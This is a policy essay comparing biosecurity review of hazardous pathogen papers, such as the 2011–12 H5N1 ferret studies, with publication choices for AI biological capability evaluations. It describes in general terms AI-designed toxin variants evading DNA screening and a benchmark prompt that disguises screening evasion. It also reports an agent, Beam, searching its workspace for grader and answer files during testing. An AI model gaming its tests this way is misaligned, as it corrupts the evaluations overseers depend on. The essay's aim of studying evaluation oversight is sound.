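Standing approval has a weakness, which is that the same task can become more dangerous as models improve. A design task may be harmless with a model that fails at every step, yet produce something usable with next year's model. An agreed limit on results would detect this change, but the evaluators would reach that limit just when the developer most needed an answer. The panel would therefore have to respond within days, and neither the ITPRB's 30-day procedure nor the proposed board's 120 days would be fast enough.

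Very few tests should need central review. NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the DURC list, according to GAO, while HHS's central group reviewed four projects in about seven years. The two counts don't cover quite the same research, because a pathogen didn't have to be on that list to need central review. Agencies may have missed some projects that deserved referral, so four is probably too low, but the right number could be several times higher and still be manageable.

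### Which AI tests resemble those projects

The closest match among AI capability tests is a laboratory experiment testing whether a model's design for a more dangerous pandemic virus works. This is an enhanced-pathogen experiment, and it should not be treated more leniently because an AI system was involved. With federal funding, it would be either banned as DGOF or sent to the ITPRB as potential DGOF research.

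Among tests that stay on a computer, the strongest candidates for central review would be those that prompt a model with its safeguards off for a complete design that could make a virus more likely to cause a pandemic. The design would have to be specific enough for a skilled person to use without much further invention. Cai and colleagues' protein-design study had a similar goal, but it covered only one protein, and even the best model would rarely have completed the whole job. A test of a stronger model on a whole virus would be a much better candidate.

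OpenAI's exercise with two pandemic experts also comes close to qualifying for central federal review. Nobody could be sure beforehand that the model would be weak at inventing threats, and a workable idea for a threat could have been dangerous even without a genetic sequence.

Another candidate for central review is a test in which researchers further train an open-weight biological model on data about dangerous human viruses to learn how much ability it can recover. The test would produce a more capable model that anyone could copy, as well as a result.

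Question benchmarks and novice trials with harmless organisms don't belong in this group, and a local committee could handle them if they needed review at all. Tests of whether a model can get dangerous sequences past DNA-synthesis companies are harder to classify. A working method could help an attacker obtain material, but the evaluator mainly needs to tell the companies quickly so that they can fix their screening, and a 90-day wait would delay the fix.

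For the remaining candidates, the most useful 2017 criterion is whether a safer alternative exists. The HHS group accepted the bird flu projects partly because it found no equally good method with less risk. AI evaluators can often use a harmless protein or organism instead, so a panel that applied this criterion seriously would turn down many of the most dangerous versions of these tests and approve the substitutes.

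## How journals and governments have reviewed hazardous biology papers

A funding review takes place before anyone knows what an experiment will find, so someone has to decide afterward how much of the results to publish. In the United States, this is mostly up to the authors and the journal. The government can ask them to leave something out, but it can rarely force them to. The best-known request concerned two papers on H5N1 bird flu in 2011 and 2012.

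### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it by 2012 had died. Nearly all of them had caught it from birds, and virologists wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread from person to person. Two NIH-funded groups studied this question, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each group made an altered virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers often use ferrets as stand-ins for people because ferrets have similar respiratory systems.

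Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before publishing it. He sent his manuscript to Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature. Enemark (2017) recounts in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that the editors of Science referred Fouchier's paper to NIH, which asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal authority to stop publication or demand changes.

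In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. HHS passed this on to the authors and editors as a non-binding request. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints an article in which board members called their recommendation "unprecedented" in the life sciences. They thought the possible harm from publishing the details outweighed the benefit.

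### The search for a way to share the details

The board's plan only made sense if people who needed the missing details could get them. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks, for example, might want to check bird samples for the same genetic changes. The US government said in December that it was working on a secure way to share the information with people who had a legitimate need for it.

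In February 2012, with no such system in place, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the problem. The group, which included the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating, read the full and redacted manuscripts under tight security.

The participants couldn't find a workable system. Someone would have had to decide who qualified for access, comply with the laws of many countries, and keep the details confidential after laboratories around the world had received them. Some participants thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details, because the methods weren't new. The group agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the results. It preferred full publication after the public had heard why the research mattered and experts had reviewed its safety.

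American export law would have added another obstacle. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, a 2018 paper on a later controversy, explains that US research information is subject to export controls unless it is published openly. Scientists may then need a licence to discuss it with foreigners. The paper says these controls would have kept the H5N1 information from public health partners abroad, who were among the people the board wanted to have it.

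Meanwhile, the journals held the papers back. In January 2012, flu researchers announced that they would suspend some of the work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

### The board's reversal

At the WHO meeting, Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. They then revised their manuscripts, and the board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider the new versions. It also received a classified security briefing and new information about how the virus was evolving in the wild.

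According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 for communicating Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific revision.

The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, because neither seemed to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the results could improve surveillance of wild viruses, and that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be withholding useful health information. Kawaoka similarly said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board had come to understand the public health implications better.

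The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus did appear to combine the two properties, so his paper could help someone cause harm. They also doubted that surveillance systems were good enough for the results to be of much use.

The 18 people disagreed about how to weigh a benefit to public health against a risk of terrorism, and also about what the manuscript showed, which should have been easier to settle. Enemark notes that none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died. That supports the majority, although virologists disagreed about whether the virus would behave the same way in people.

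Nature published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and Science published Fouchier's in June. The board also urged the government to quickly develop a system for sharing sensitive findings with selected people, because it expected more papers to need one.

### The Dutch export licence

In April 2012 the Dutch government told Fouchier that he also needed an export permit to send his revised manuscript to Science, an American journal.

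The European Union controls exports of goods and technology with both civil and military uses, including highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses. Nobody in Europe had applied these rules to a scientific manuscript before the Dutch government did. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) says that many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper outright but had no other legal way to control it.

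CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that Fouchier first intended to publish without an export permit. Doing so could have brought him up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. After Dutch officials held a closed meeting with scientists and security experts, he applied under protest, and the government granted the permit on April 27.

Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the requirement in court. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier's lawyer argued that both exemptions applied. In September 2013 a district court rejected both arguments. It ruled that the research wasn't basic because making an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. It also ruled that the paper went beyond publicly known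 methods, and cited Science's willingness to publish it as a sign that it was new. By that reasoning, hardly any paper that a leading journal would accept could qualify for the public-domain exemption.

An appeal court set this ruling aside in mid-2015 without deciding whether the government had the right to require a permit. Fouchier had already received one, so the court saw nothing left to dispute. Van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who helped develop his country's biosecurity code for scientists, complained in *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) of a "continuing lack of clarity" about the policy's legal basis. He told Arms Control Law that researchers generally assumed they still had to apply for a permit.

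He also pointed out that, under the rule, a Dutch scientist who published in a Dutch journal would formally have exported nothing, even though people all over the world could read the paper within minutes.

The Dutch government had the legal power that the American board lacked, but it still had to choose between letting everyone read the paper and letting nobody outside the EU receive it. Enemark therefore proposes a third option, a permit to send the findings only to selected recipients. The WHO meeting couldn't solve the confidentiality problem, and this permit wouldn't either, but having one government choose a few recipients is much easier than setting up a system for the whole world.

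### What happens when review begins at the end

When the board first saw the manuscripts, the altered viruses already existed and Fouchier had spoken about his at a conference. It was too late to ask for a safer experiment, so the board could only recommend how much of the finished work to publish.

The researchers had not avoided oversight. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that Fouchier had complied with American and Dutch rules and that his laboratory had been upgraded for the project. Fouchier had also sat on the advisory board for the Dutch biosecurity code. But the rules he followed mostly covered keeping the virus inside the laboratory, and the trouble started when he wanted to publish.

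The advisory board had seen the need for earlier review and proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research in 2007. *Why has not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that the framework had still received no official response when the H5N1 papers arrived in late 2011. The government issued the first DURC policy in March 2012, just before the board reversed its recommendation.

Earlier review would have helped, but a later review would still have been necessary. Fouchier and his team were surprised by how well their experiment worked, so a committee that read the proposal might have underestimated the risk too. Van der Bruggen wanted scientists to consider dual use when they apply for funding and throughout the project. The Dutch academy of sciences recommended a permanent commission to advise them, but in October 2014 the government decided to rely on its existing offices,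 which Van der Bruggen considered less independent because they were part of the government.

An early review can at least settle some practical questions before anyone has a result to defend. The researchers could agree on who will hold sensitive details, who else may need them, and who will decide what to publish if the experiment works better than expected. Fouchier, Kawaoka and the board had to deal with these questions in a few months, in public, while two journals waited. Ehrlich, a retired judge who had served on the board, found in his retrospective *H5N1* (2014) that people still disagreed about how to oversee dual-use research.

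### Why the US government could only ask

The main American rule on restricting scientific results is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985. Officials were worried that the Soviet Union was benefiting from open American science, but the directive says that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It excludes work such as proprietary product development.

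The directive makes classification the way to control federally funded fundamental research when national security requires it. Agencies may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified research of this kind unless a statute allows it. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

Classification would have been a poor way to handle the H5N1 papers. Only people with security clearances can read classified work, and a veterinary laboratory in a country with infected poultry is unlikely to employ anyone who has one. Fouchier's results were also in Rotterdam, where American secrecy rules did not apply, although his laboratory had accepted NIH's conditions in return for funding.

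NSDD-189 doesn't stop an agency from refusing to fund an experiment, or a scientist from voluntarily withholding information. It is less clear how far an agency can restrict publication through grant conditions. The July 2026 policy, which doesn't mention the directive, makes some grants conditional on a risk mitigation plan that can include "information sharing management". A requirement to notify a journal is unlikely to conflict with the directive, but if NIH used a plan to forbid publication of unclassified results, that would be hard to reconcile with it.

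### What journals do on their own

Journals can refuse any paper, and they were considering security before the H5N1 dispute. In 2002 Science published a paper by US scientists who had made live poliovirus using genetic material bought over the internet. Enemark recounts that a member of Congress introduced a resolution accusing the journal of publishing a "blueprint" for terrorists.

In February 2003 a group of editors and scientists published a joint statement in several leading journals, including Science and Nature. They said that papers must contain enough detail for other scientists to check the work. They also accepted that an editor might occasionally conclude that the potential harm of publishing a paper outweighed the benefit to society, in which case the authors should change it or the journal should not publish it. They left that judgement to each journal.

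Editors have rarely faced a public dispute of this kind, and Enemark describes only a few controversial papers in the decade before H5N1. These included papers from two groups in 2005 on the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic. The government referred the papers to its new advisory board, which agreed that they should be published.

A later case showed that one journal's refusal may not keep a paper from being published. Researchers at the University of Alberta, led by David Evans, built the horsepox virus from DNA ordered by mail. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, and critics feared that publishing the work would help someone recreate smallpox. Science and Nature Communications declined the paper, but PLOS ONE published it in January 2018.

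PLOS ONE may well have been right to publish the paper. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* defends publication by arguing that much of the information was already available and that a methods section usually describes a general path rather than step-by-step instructions. It concludes that the paper would mainly help experienced people. This is only partly reassuring, since experienced people are also the most likely to succeed.

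Whichever journal was right, the refusals did not keep the work out of print. Authors can submit to one journal after another until an editor accepts, and that editor may not know about the earlier editors' concerns. Many authors can also post a manuscript online without a journal.

### The publication clause in the July 2026 policy

The July 2026 policy leaves journal review voluntary. The U.S. Government requires authors to disclose certain facts about research covered by the policy, but only if the journal asks for such details in the cover letter. The authors must then describe:

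- the precautions they took;
- any steps to reduce information risks that their funder required;
- whether their institutional review entity has reviewed the research.

This clause doesn't require authors to disclose anything unless the journal asks. Only researchers with a risk mitigation plan might have to tell the journal anyway.

The policy is even less demanding of journals. They "should consider" setting up review procedures for potential DGOF research, and editors "could consider" giving such manuscripts stricter review than usual. The government doesn't suggest what that review should involve or whom an editor should consult. The policy gives the ITPRB no role in reviewing manuscripts.

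Universities have a firmer duty to avoid publicly releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety and security of life-sciences research. The policy doesn't specify whether a scientist's journal article counts as a release by her university. If it does, a cautious university might want to read sensitive papers before its researchers submit them, which would again raise the question of what NSDD-189 permits.

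The government may be relying on its funding ban to prevent most of these disputes. Wain-Hobson reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, which would mean fewer such papers. But the ban doesn't apply to privately funded work, and an experiment that looked safe beforehand can still produce a hazardous result. Researchers who did a study entirely on a computer would also normally have nothing to disclose under the publication clause, because of the computational exemption.

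### A paper with some of its data behind a gate

In October 2025 Science published a computational study that contained hazardous information, which the authors arranged to share only with selected people. The advisory board had wanted a similar arrangement for the H5N1 papers.

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* traces the study to autumn 2023, when the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began to worry that people could use open-source AI tools to redesign known toxins. DNA-screening software looks for sequences that resemble dangerous ones, so a redesigned toxin might differ enough to pass and still be harmful.

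In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to generate thousands of variants of toxins and other dangerous proteins, then ran them through the software that screens DNA orders. They worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. Some of the variants got past the software. Before publishing, the team, which included people from DNA-synthesis and screening companies, developed updates that flagged many more of the variants. Computer security researchers similarly give a software company time to fix a flaw before they announce it.

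The finding was useful to anyone who buys or regulates DNA screening, but the list of variants that escaped detection would also have helped an attacker. The authors therefore published the finding but kept the sensitive data and code out of the paper. Microsoft describes this as part of a "modified approach to peer review".

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the restricted material. It sorts the data and code into tiers by hazard, from fairly safe summaries to sensitive technical data and the software itself. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they want to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign a use agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material more widely if the material becomes less dangerous,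 and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

It is unclear how many people have applied since October 2025, how many the committee has turned down, or how long its decisions take. These figures would show whether the system works. If a small screening company has to wait months for the data, it may keep missing variants that its competitors can catch. If the committee approves nearly everyone, it may be stopping few people who shouldn't have the data.

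The arrangement resolves several of the problems that the WHO meeting could not resolve in 2012. An organisation is in charge, a procedure determines who qualifies for access, and a contract binds those who receive it. IBBIS also has an easier job than the WHO group would have had, because its main users are a fairly small number of screening companies and researchers, whereas health laboratories in dozens of countries might have needed the H5N1 details during an outbreak.

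Some participants in the WHO group objected that skilled scientists could work out the missing details, and that objection still applies. Horvitz originally worried about tools that anyone can download, and a capable person could use them to generate new variants without asking IBBIS for the old ones. She would still have to find out which variants got past the screening software, so the restrictions would slow her down. Enemark similarly argues, about the H5N1 papers, that collecting scattered information in one paper can increase the risk even if all of it is already public.

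The variants may also be less dangerous than they sound. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann et al., 2025) tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory and found that the design tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and evaded screening. Checking the designs also took a lot of time, skill and money. These findings could become outdated as the tools improve, so the case for restricting the data rests partly on what future tools will be able to do with it.

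The restrictions also make the study harder to check. A scientist who doubts the results needs the restricted data to test them, and must request it from IBBIS, where Tessa Alexanian, one of the paper's authors, works. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated critics unfairly, and it makes sense for people who understand the material to look after it. But an access committee with no ties to the authors would be better placed to handle critics' requests.

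## What AI evaluators publish and what they hold back

Most results of AI biological evaluations never go to a journal. Developers publish them in system cards like the one for GPT-6.2, and outside groups post preprints or blog articles. No editor decides whether these come out, so the people who ran the test usually choose what to release. They can publish some parts of an evaluation report and withhold others.

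### The parts of a report

| Part | What a reader gains | What a misuser might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate score | A comparison with experts and other models | A guide to which model to use |
| Task description | An idea of what the score measures | Little, if the task is already well known |
| Test items | The means to repeat the test and find wrong answers | Good questions to ask, sometimes with answers |
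| Prompts and elicitation method | A way to judge whether the testers got the model's best work | A working way to get the same help |
| Model outputs | A check on the grading | The dangerous content itself |
| Threat model | The link between the test and a real danger | Little from a general account, more from a detailed plan |

Elicitation is everything testers do to get the best performance out of an AI model, such as rewording a prompt, supplying tools or allowing more attempts. A threat model describes who might misuse the AI model, for what, and how the AI model would help.

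The score is usually the safest part of an evaluation to publish, though it can help an attacker choose a model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks Beam, a new open-weight model, against twelve other open models by how well they get DNA sequences past screening software. Beam came eleventh by average score (27.9%), but fifth when only the best of three attempts at each sequence counted (51.6%). A misuser willing to try several times would care more about the second figure.

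Readers also need to know some of the method to understand a score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the earlier o1 on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which makes the test, asked both models to pick every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Outsiders could explain the difference because OpenAI had disclosed the format, which wouldn't help an attacker.

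Other details of elicitation are more dangerous, because a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse will work for anyone who copies it. Model outputs can be even more dangerous, and few readers need them. An outside expert could check a sample of the grading in private.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting these tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) want developers to describe their threat model in general terms by stating the type of attacker, the type of weapon and the AI capability that worries them. Their sample text describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. This lets a reader judge whether a test is relevant without helping an attacker.

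### One missing prompt

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the SecureBio benchmark that includes the screening-evasion task. In one of the other two tasks, an AI agent designs DNA fragments that a laboratory can join into a longer sequence, and in the other it writes a program for a robot that joins them. Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task and compared them with human experts, who spent 175 hours on the same work. They published the scores, refusal rates, tools and scoring criteria for all three tasks and the prompts for two, but omitted the screening-evasion prompt "for safety reasons".

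That prompt deserves more caution than an ordinary exam question. Liu and colleagues wrote it to conceal the task's purpose. Three of the eight models refused it every time and a fourth refused it 90% of the time, but the other four almost never refused. Anyone who had the prompt could reuse it with a different sequence.

At the end of the paper, they acknowledge that publishing such results could draw attention to a dangerous capability. They think the benefits of testing outweigh this risk, partly because they left out the prompt and partly because the tasks cover capabilities already documented in public literature. The second reason doesn't fit the screening-evasion task. Elsewhere, they write that this task has no published protocol and that the literature doesn't describe methods for this kind of disguise. If so, they had a stronger reason to withhold the prompt than they gave, and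 a weaker reason to think the rest of the description was harmless.

The authors seem to have made the decision themselves. They thank only SecureBio colleagues for feedback on the manuscript. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a major machine-learning conference, so outside referees presumably read it, but it is unclear whether any of them saw the missing prompt or knew much about biosecurity. The task is not secret from everyone, since Reflection AI and other developers have run it on their models.

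Readers can check a good deal from the published parts. According to the abstract, every model tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. The refusal rates show that this can't be right for screening evasion, because three models never attempted it. The evidence for the claim on that task comes from the four models that rarely refused.

The two published prompts show that the human experts in the fragment-design task received design rules that the models had to work out for themselves, which makes the models' lead more impressive. But the experts had to write code for a job they would normally do with a design tool, and Liu and colleagues admit that this may have lowered the experts' scores. Readers can't make the same comparison of instructions for the screening-evasion task.

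### Two examples out of 107

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) held back much more in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. Their benchmark measures whether AI agents refuse the right requests, using 46 "Red-Team" tasks, which are invented requests with a hidden hazard, and 61 legitimate "Routine" tasks adapted from published research. They tested sixteen combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks and from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks. Nearly every combination refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks.

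Wintermute and colleagues released one task of each kind. In the Red-Team example, a user asks for help producing a protein, and an agent has to inspect an attached sequence file to discover that the protein is toxic. In the Routine example, the user asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom work, but the wording could trigger a filter. The pair is a good illustration of the researchers' argument that safeguards react to alarming words and miss hazards hidden in data.

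It can't show that the other 105 tasks are as good. The main finding depends on the labels. If some of the hidden hazards are trivial, or some of the routine work is riskier than the authors think, the refusal rates mean something different. Fourteen experts wrote the tasks and the project reviewed them internally, but Wintermute and colleagues do not mention an outside reviewer.

Wintermute and colleagues restricted the full set of tasks because this was "consistent with accepted biosecurity research practice", without citing a particular rule. That is a good reason to withhold the Red-Team tasks, many of which are ready-made requests that get past filters, but a poor one for withholding the Routine tasks. Each Routine task refers to a published study in which it would have been relevant, and they point out that refusing these tasks would be stricter than the safeguards at scientific journals.

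### Tests written to be published

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by leaving out the most dangerous material when they write the test. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released all 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They argued that private tests were holding back research on reducing misuse, including unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

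To make the questions safe to publish, the team asked about knowledge that leads up to a hazard, lies close to it or forms one part of it. They consulted outside biosecurity experts about which areas to cover, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. They also removed sensitive items and had lawyers check the US export rules. This is more checking than either of the 2026 benchmark papers describes, though the team still made the final decision.

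Anyone can run a public test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a coding model a score of 78.1% on 1,273 biology questions from WMDP, while three comparable open models scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. A sceptic could rerun the test on all four. Outsiders can also look for mistakes in the questions. McCaslin and colleagues cite research that found scores on WMDP's biology questions levelling off well below 100%, which suggests that some of the official answers may be wrong.

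The disadvantage is that the questions only approximate the danger. Li and colleagues think a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score doesn't show that the model could put that knowledge together to make a weapon.

SecureBio also excluded explicitly hazardous material from the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, according to Reflection AI. SecureBio issues dated versions of the test that developers run themselves, and the July 2026 version has 279 questions. SecureBio's terms for sharing these versions are unclear.

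### What developers leave out

Reed and colleagues used the STREAM standard to assess the developers' spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report satisfied 16 of the 23 relevant criteria, fully or in part. But none included a sample question, a full description of the elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for example, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether these tested recall or planning.

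All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, which came out after the reports, so the gaps they found are unsurprising. They also thought reporting had been getting more detailed.

For each benchmark, Reflection AI's 2026 report gives the version, the number of questions and the scoring method, and usually a comparison with human experts, but it includes no test questions. OpenAI similarly described its new tests for GPT-6.2 but withheld what its two pandemic experts got the model to produce.

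Reflection AI also ran a trial with twenty people who had no scientific education beyond school. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, and each could use only one assigned model, either Beam or a rival. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, worked with two influenza specialists on a marking scheme that listed 14 things a workable plan should contain. They left several key items out of the scheme so that it wouldn't be hazardous.

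The concern was reasonable, but leaving steps out of the scheme was an odd way to address it. The grader used the incomplete scheme, so a participant could score well without the missing steps and got no credit for them if the model supplied them. Nemesys could have given the grader a full scheme and let Reflection AI publish a shorter one.

The omission probably made little difference in this trial, because 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but each group had only ten people, one person using the rival model scored 56, and no group worked without AI. Readers can see these problems because the company published the spread of scores as well as the averages.

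STREAM offers a better way to handle details too dangerous to publish. The developer gives them to an independent organisation, such as a government AI security institute, and includes the organisation's statement in the report. The organisation could confirm, for instance, that the testers had tried hard to get past the model's safeguards, without revealing how. Anthropic has gone further and let outsiders review an unredacted report.

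McCaslin and colleagues also recommend publishing a sample question with the sensitive parts blacked out. Their invented example hides the pathogen and nearly all of the answer, but readers can still see how much detail a good answer required. The idea is practical, since OpenAI had published redacted questions in 2024.

Two of ABC-Bench's authors, Nedungadi and Donoughe, also helped write the STREAM standard. It applies to developers' model reports, not benchmark papers, so they didn't break their own rule. But a short statement from an outsider who had read the missing prompt would have taken little effort and answered some of the questions about it.

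STREAM has 28 criteria, which were discussed with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profits. They cover how well a report describes a test, not the quality of the test, so a thorough report on a bad test could meet all of them. The first version is designed for benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on human trials like Reflection AI's.

### The cost of secrecy

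Small faults in a test can change its result, and outsiders can't find them if they see only a score. Reflection AI noticed that some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the marking software treat a clear answer as missing. The company fixed and disclosed the problem. Without the fix, those models would have looked less capable than they were.

Secrecy also means people have to trust claims of both danger and safety. If governments tighten the rules on DNA screening because agents outperform experts at evading it, they will be relying partly on a task that few people have read. When Reflection AI calls Beam's contribution to biological risk "immaterial", it helps justify releasing a model that nobody can withdraw afterward.

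Both organisations have a stake in their own results. SecureBio's work depends on people taking biological risks from AI seriously, and Reflection AI wants people to use its models. There is no sign that either has distorted its figures, but an outsider can't rule this out without repeating the tests, and repeating the withheld parts requires the organisations' help.

### The case for secrecy

The risk of misuse is a good enough reason to withhold dangerous outputs and prompts that defeat safeguards. People could use them immediately, and evaluators can't take them back after publication. Most test questions are less dangerous, but publishing them creates a different problem.

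Language models learn from text on the internet. If a benchmark's questions and answers are published online, a later model may memorise them and get a score that overstates its ability. Evaluators call this contamination. Pathogen research has no equivalent, because publishing an experiment doesn't change how the virus behaves when another laboratory repeats it.

VirBench tests AI agents that retrieve viral sequence data. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) provides the code needed to run the tests but not the full dataset, which researchers can request from the authors.

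Publishing the tasks could also make a model look safer than it is. A developer could train a model to refuse the exact Red-Team requests in BioSecBench-Refusal, or to answer the Routine ones, without improving how it handles other requests. This is a better reason to keep the Routine tasks private than the one Wintermute and colleagues gave.

Some agents already look for the answers to their tests. During Reflection AI's tests, Beam searched its workspace for files whose names suggested graders, marking schemes or expected answers, but found nothing useful. A marking scheme on a public website would be easier to find, especially in tests that give the agent a search engine.

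Still, contamination doesn't justify withholding everything forever. Reed and colleagues note that one sample question poses much less risk than a whole benchmark. When evaluators replace a set of harmless questions, they could publish the old ones so that outsiders can check the answers. A score on a public test can also remain informative. Memorised answers normally raise a score, so Code World Model's relatively low result on WMDP is some evidence that it knows less than its rivals, provided nobody trained it to forget the answers.

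Evaluators should say whether they are withholding material because of hazard or contamination, since the reason affects who can have access. Someone needs to check who is requesting a hazardous prompt and why. If contamination is the only concern, a promise not to post the questions or train a model on them may be enough, and far more people could check the results.

### Review without a journal

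AI evaluators already publish their conclusions and withhold the details, an idea they adopted from the H5N1 bird flu dispute. This should work better for AI tests than it would have for bird flu. Health officials needed the details of the H5N1 papers to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, but most readers of a system card only need to know what the model can do and how good the evidence is.

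For a 2025 paper on DNA screening, Science accepted an arrangement in which an outside organisation controls access to the sensitive data. The same arrangement would suit private benchmarks. A critic who wants to check VirBench has to ask its authors for the questions, and may get no answer once they have moved on to other work.

Confidential refereeing also transfers fairly well. A journal's referees can read a full manuscript before the public sees any of it, and STREAM's independent organisation similarly reviews the details a developer withholds. Machine-learning conferences could ask authors to show withheld prompts to one or two referees who understand biosecurity. System card reviews would have to be much faster than a journal's, and a referee would need to start while the tests were still running.

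The power to refuse publication in dual-use research oversight doesn't carry over to AI capability tests. A conference can reject a benchmark paper, but its authors can post it online the same day, and a developer publishes its own system card. An independent researcher who publishes on a blog may have no one to consult, even if she wants a second opinion.

A developer can also choose who vouches for its report, and could look for a more agreeable reviewer if the first one objected. The reviewer's statement should therefore list what the developer showed them and include any objections. STREAM already asks developers to report notable disagreements about how to interpret the results, and they should also report disagreements about what to withhold.

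## Why controls on funding and laboratories do not reach cheap software tests

An independent researcher with a blog can often run tests of an AI model and publish them without asking anyone. A virologist rarely can, because an experiment typically requires a federal grant, an employer, a suitable laboratory, materials that only some suppliers sell, and trained staff. Each of these gives somebody else a chance to stop the experiment. NIH can refuse the money, the university can close the laboratory, the supplier can turn down the order, and a technician who thinks the work is reckless can report it.

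Someone who tests an AI model on her own laptop may need none of these things.

### What a university has to lose

The July 2026 policy relies mainly on funding for enforcement. If an institution breaks the oversight or reporting rules, the U.S. Government can immediately revoke its current funding and make it ineligible for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. A researcher who deliberately answers "neither" about a dangerous project risks the same penalties.

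Agencies are also supposed to add a clause to every life-sciences grant and contract about the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A false statement breaks that law only if it is "material", which roughly means it could influence whether the government pays. Under the new clause, recipients confirm in advance that complying with the policy is material. A university that won a grant with a false attestation would then struggle to argue that the attestation was a formality. The Act still covers only people who knew a claim was false or were reckless about it, so an honest mistake isn't fraud.

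The government can also treat a researcher's violation as her university's. This may be the most effective part of the arrangement, because federal officials cannot watch every laboratory, but a university that depends on grants has a strong reason to watch its own. A legal summary on Mondaq warns institutions that they will need "defensible procedures" for deciding how to categorize a project.

None of this is much of a threat to a company that has never had a federal grant and doesn't want one. The drafters concede that reaching every US entity will take new legislation. The 2025 executive order had directed OSTP to develop a strategy for research without federal funding. Earlier policies did not cover such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The July policy leaves the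 problem to its working group.

### Rules that attach to the material

Private laboratories must still follow some rules. The United States has no general law on laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties, but the Congressional Research Service describes the Federal Select Agent Program as a partial exception. The program regulates the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins, so a private company that wants to keep anthrax bacteria must register even if it pays for everything itself. The July policy leaves this program in force.

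The law can regulate private laboratories in this way because pathogens are physical. Somebody has to obtain them, store them and control who handles them, and an inspector can visit the building where they are kept.

A person who asks a model about anthrax doesn't possess, use or transfer any. An AI test comes under the program only if someone handles a listed pathogen, regardless of who paid for the test or whether the idea came from software.

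### What a test costs

Suppose a retired engineer wants to test Claude Opus 5.5 on virology with a set of 500 questions. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. If each question takes 500 tokens and each answer 1,500, she sends 250,000 tokens and gets back 750,000. At the model's list price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, she pays $1 for the questions and $15 for the answers, or $16 in total.

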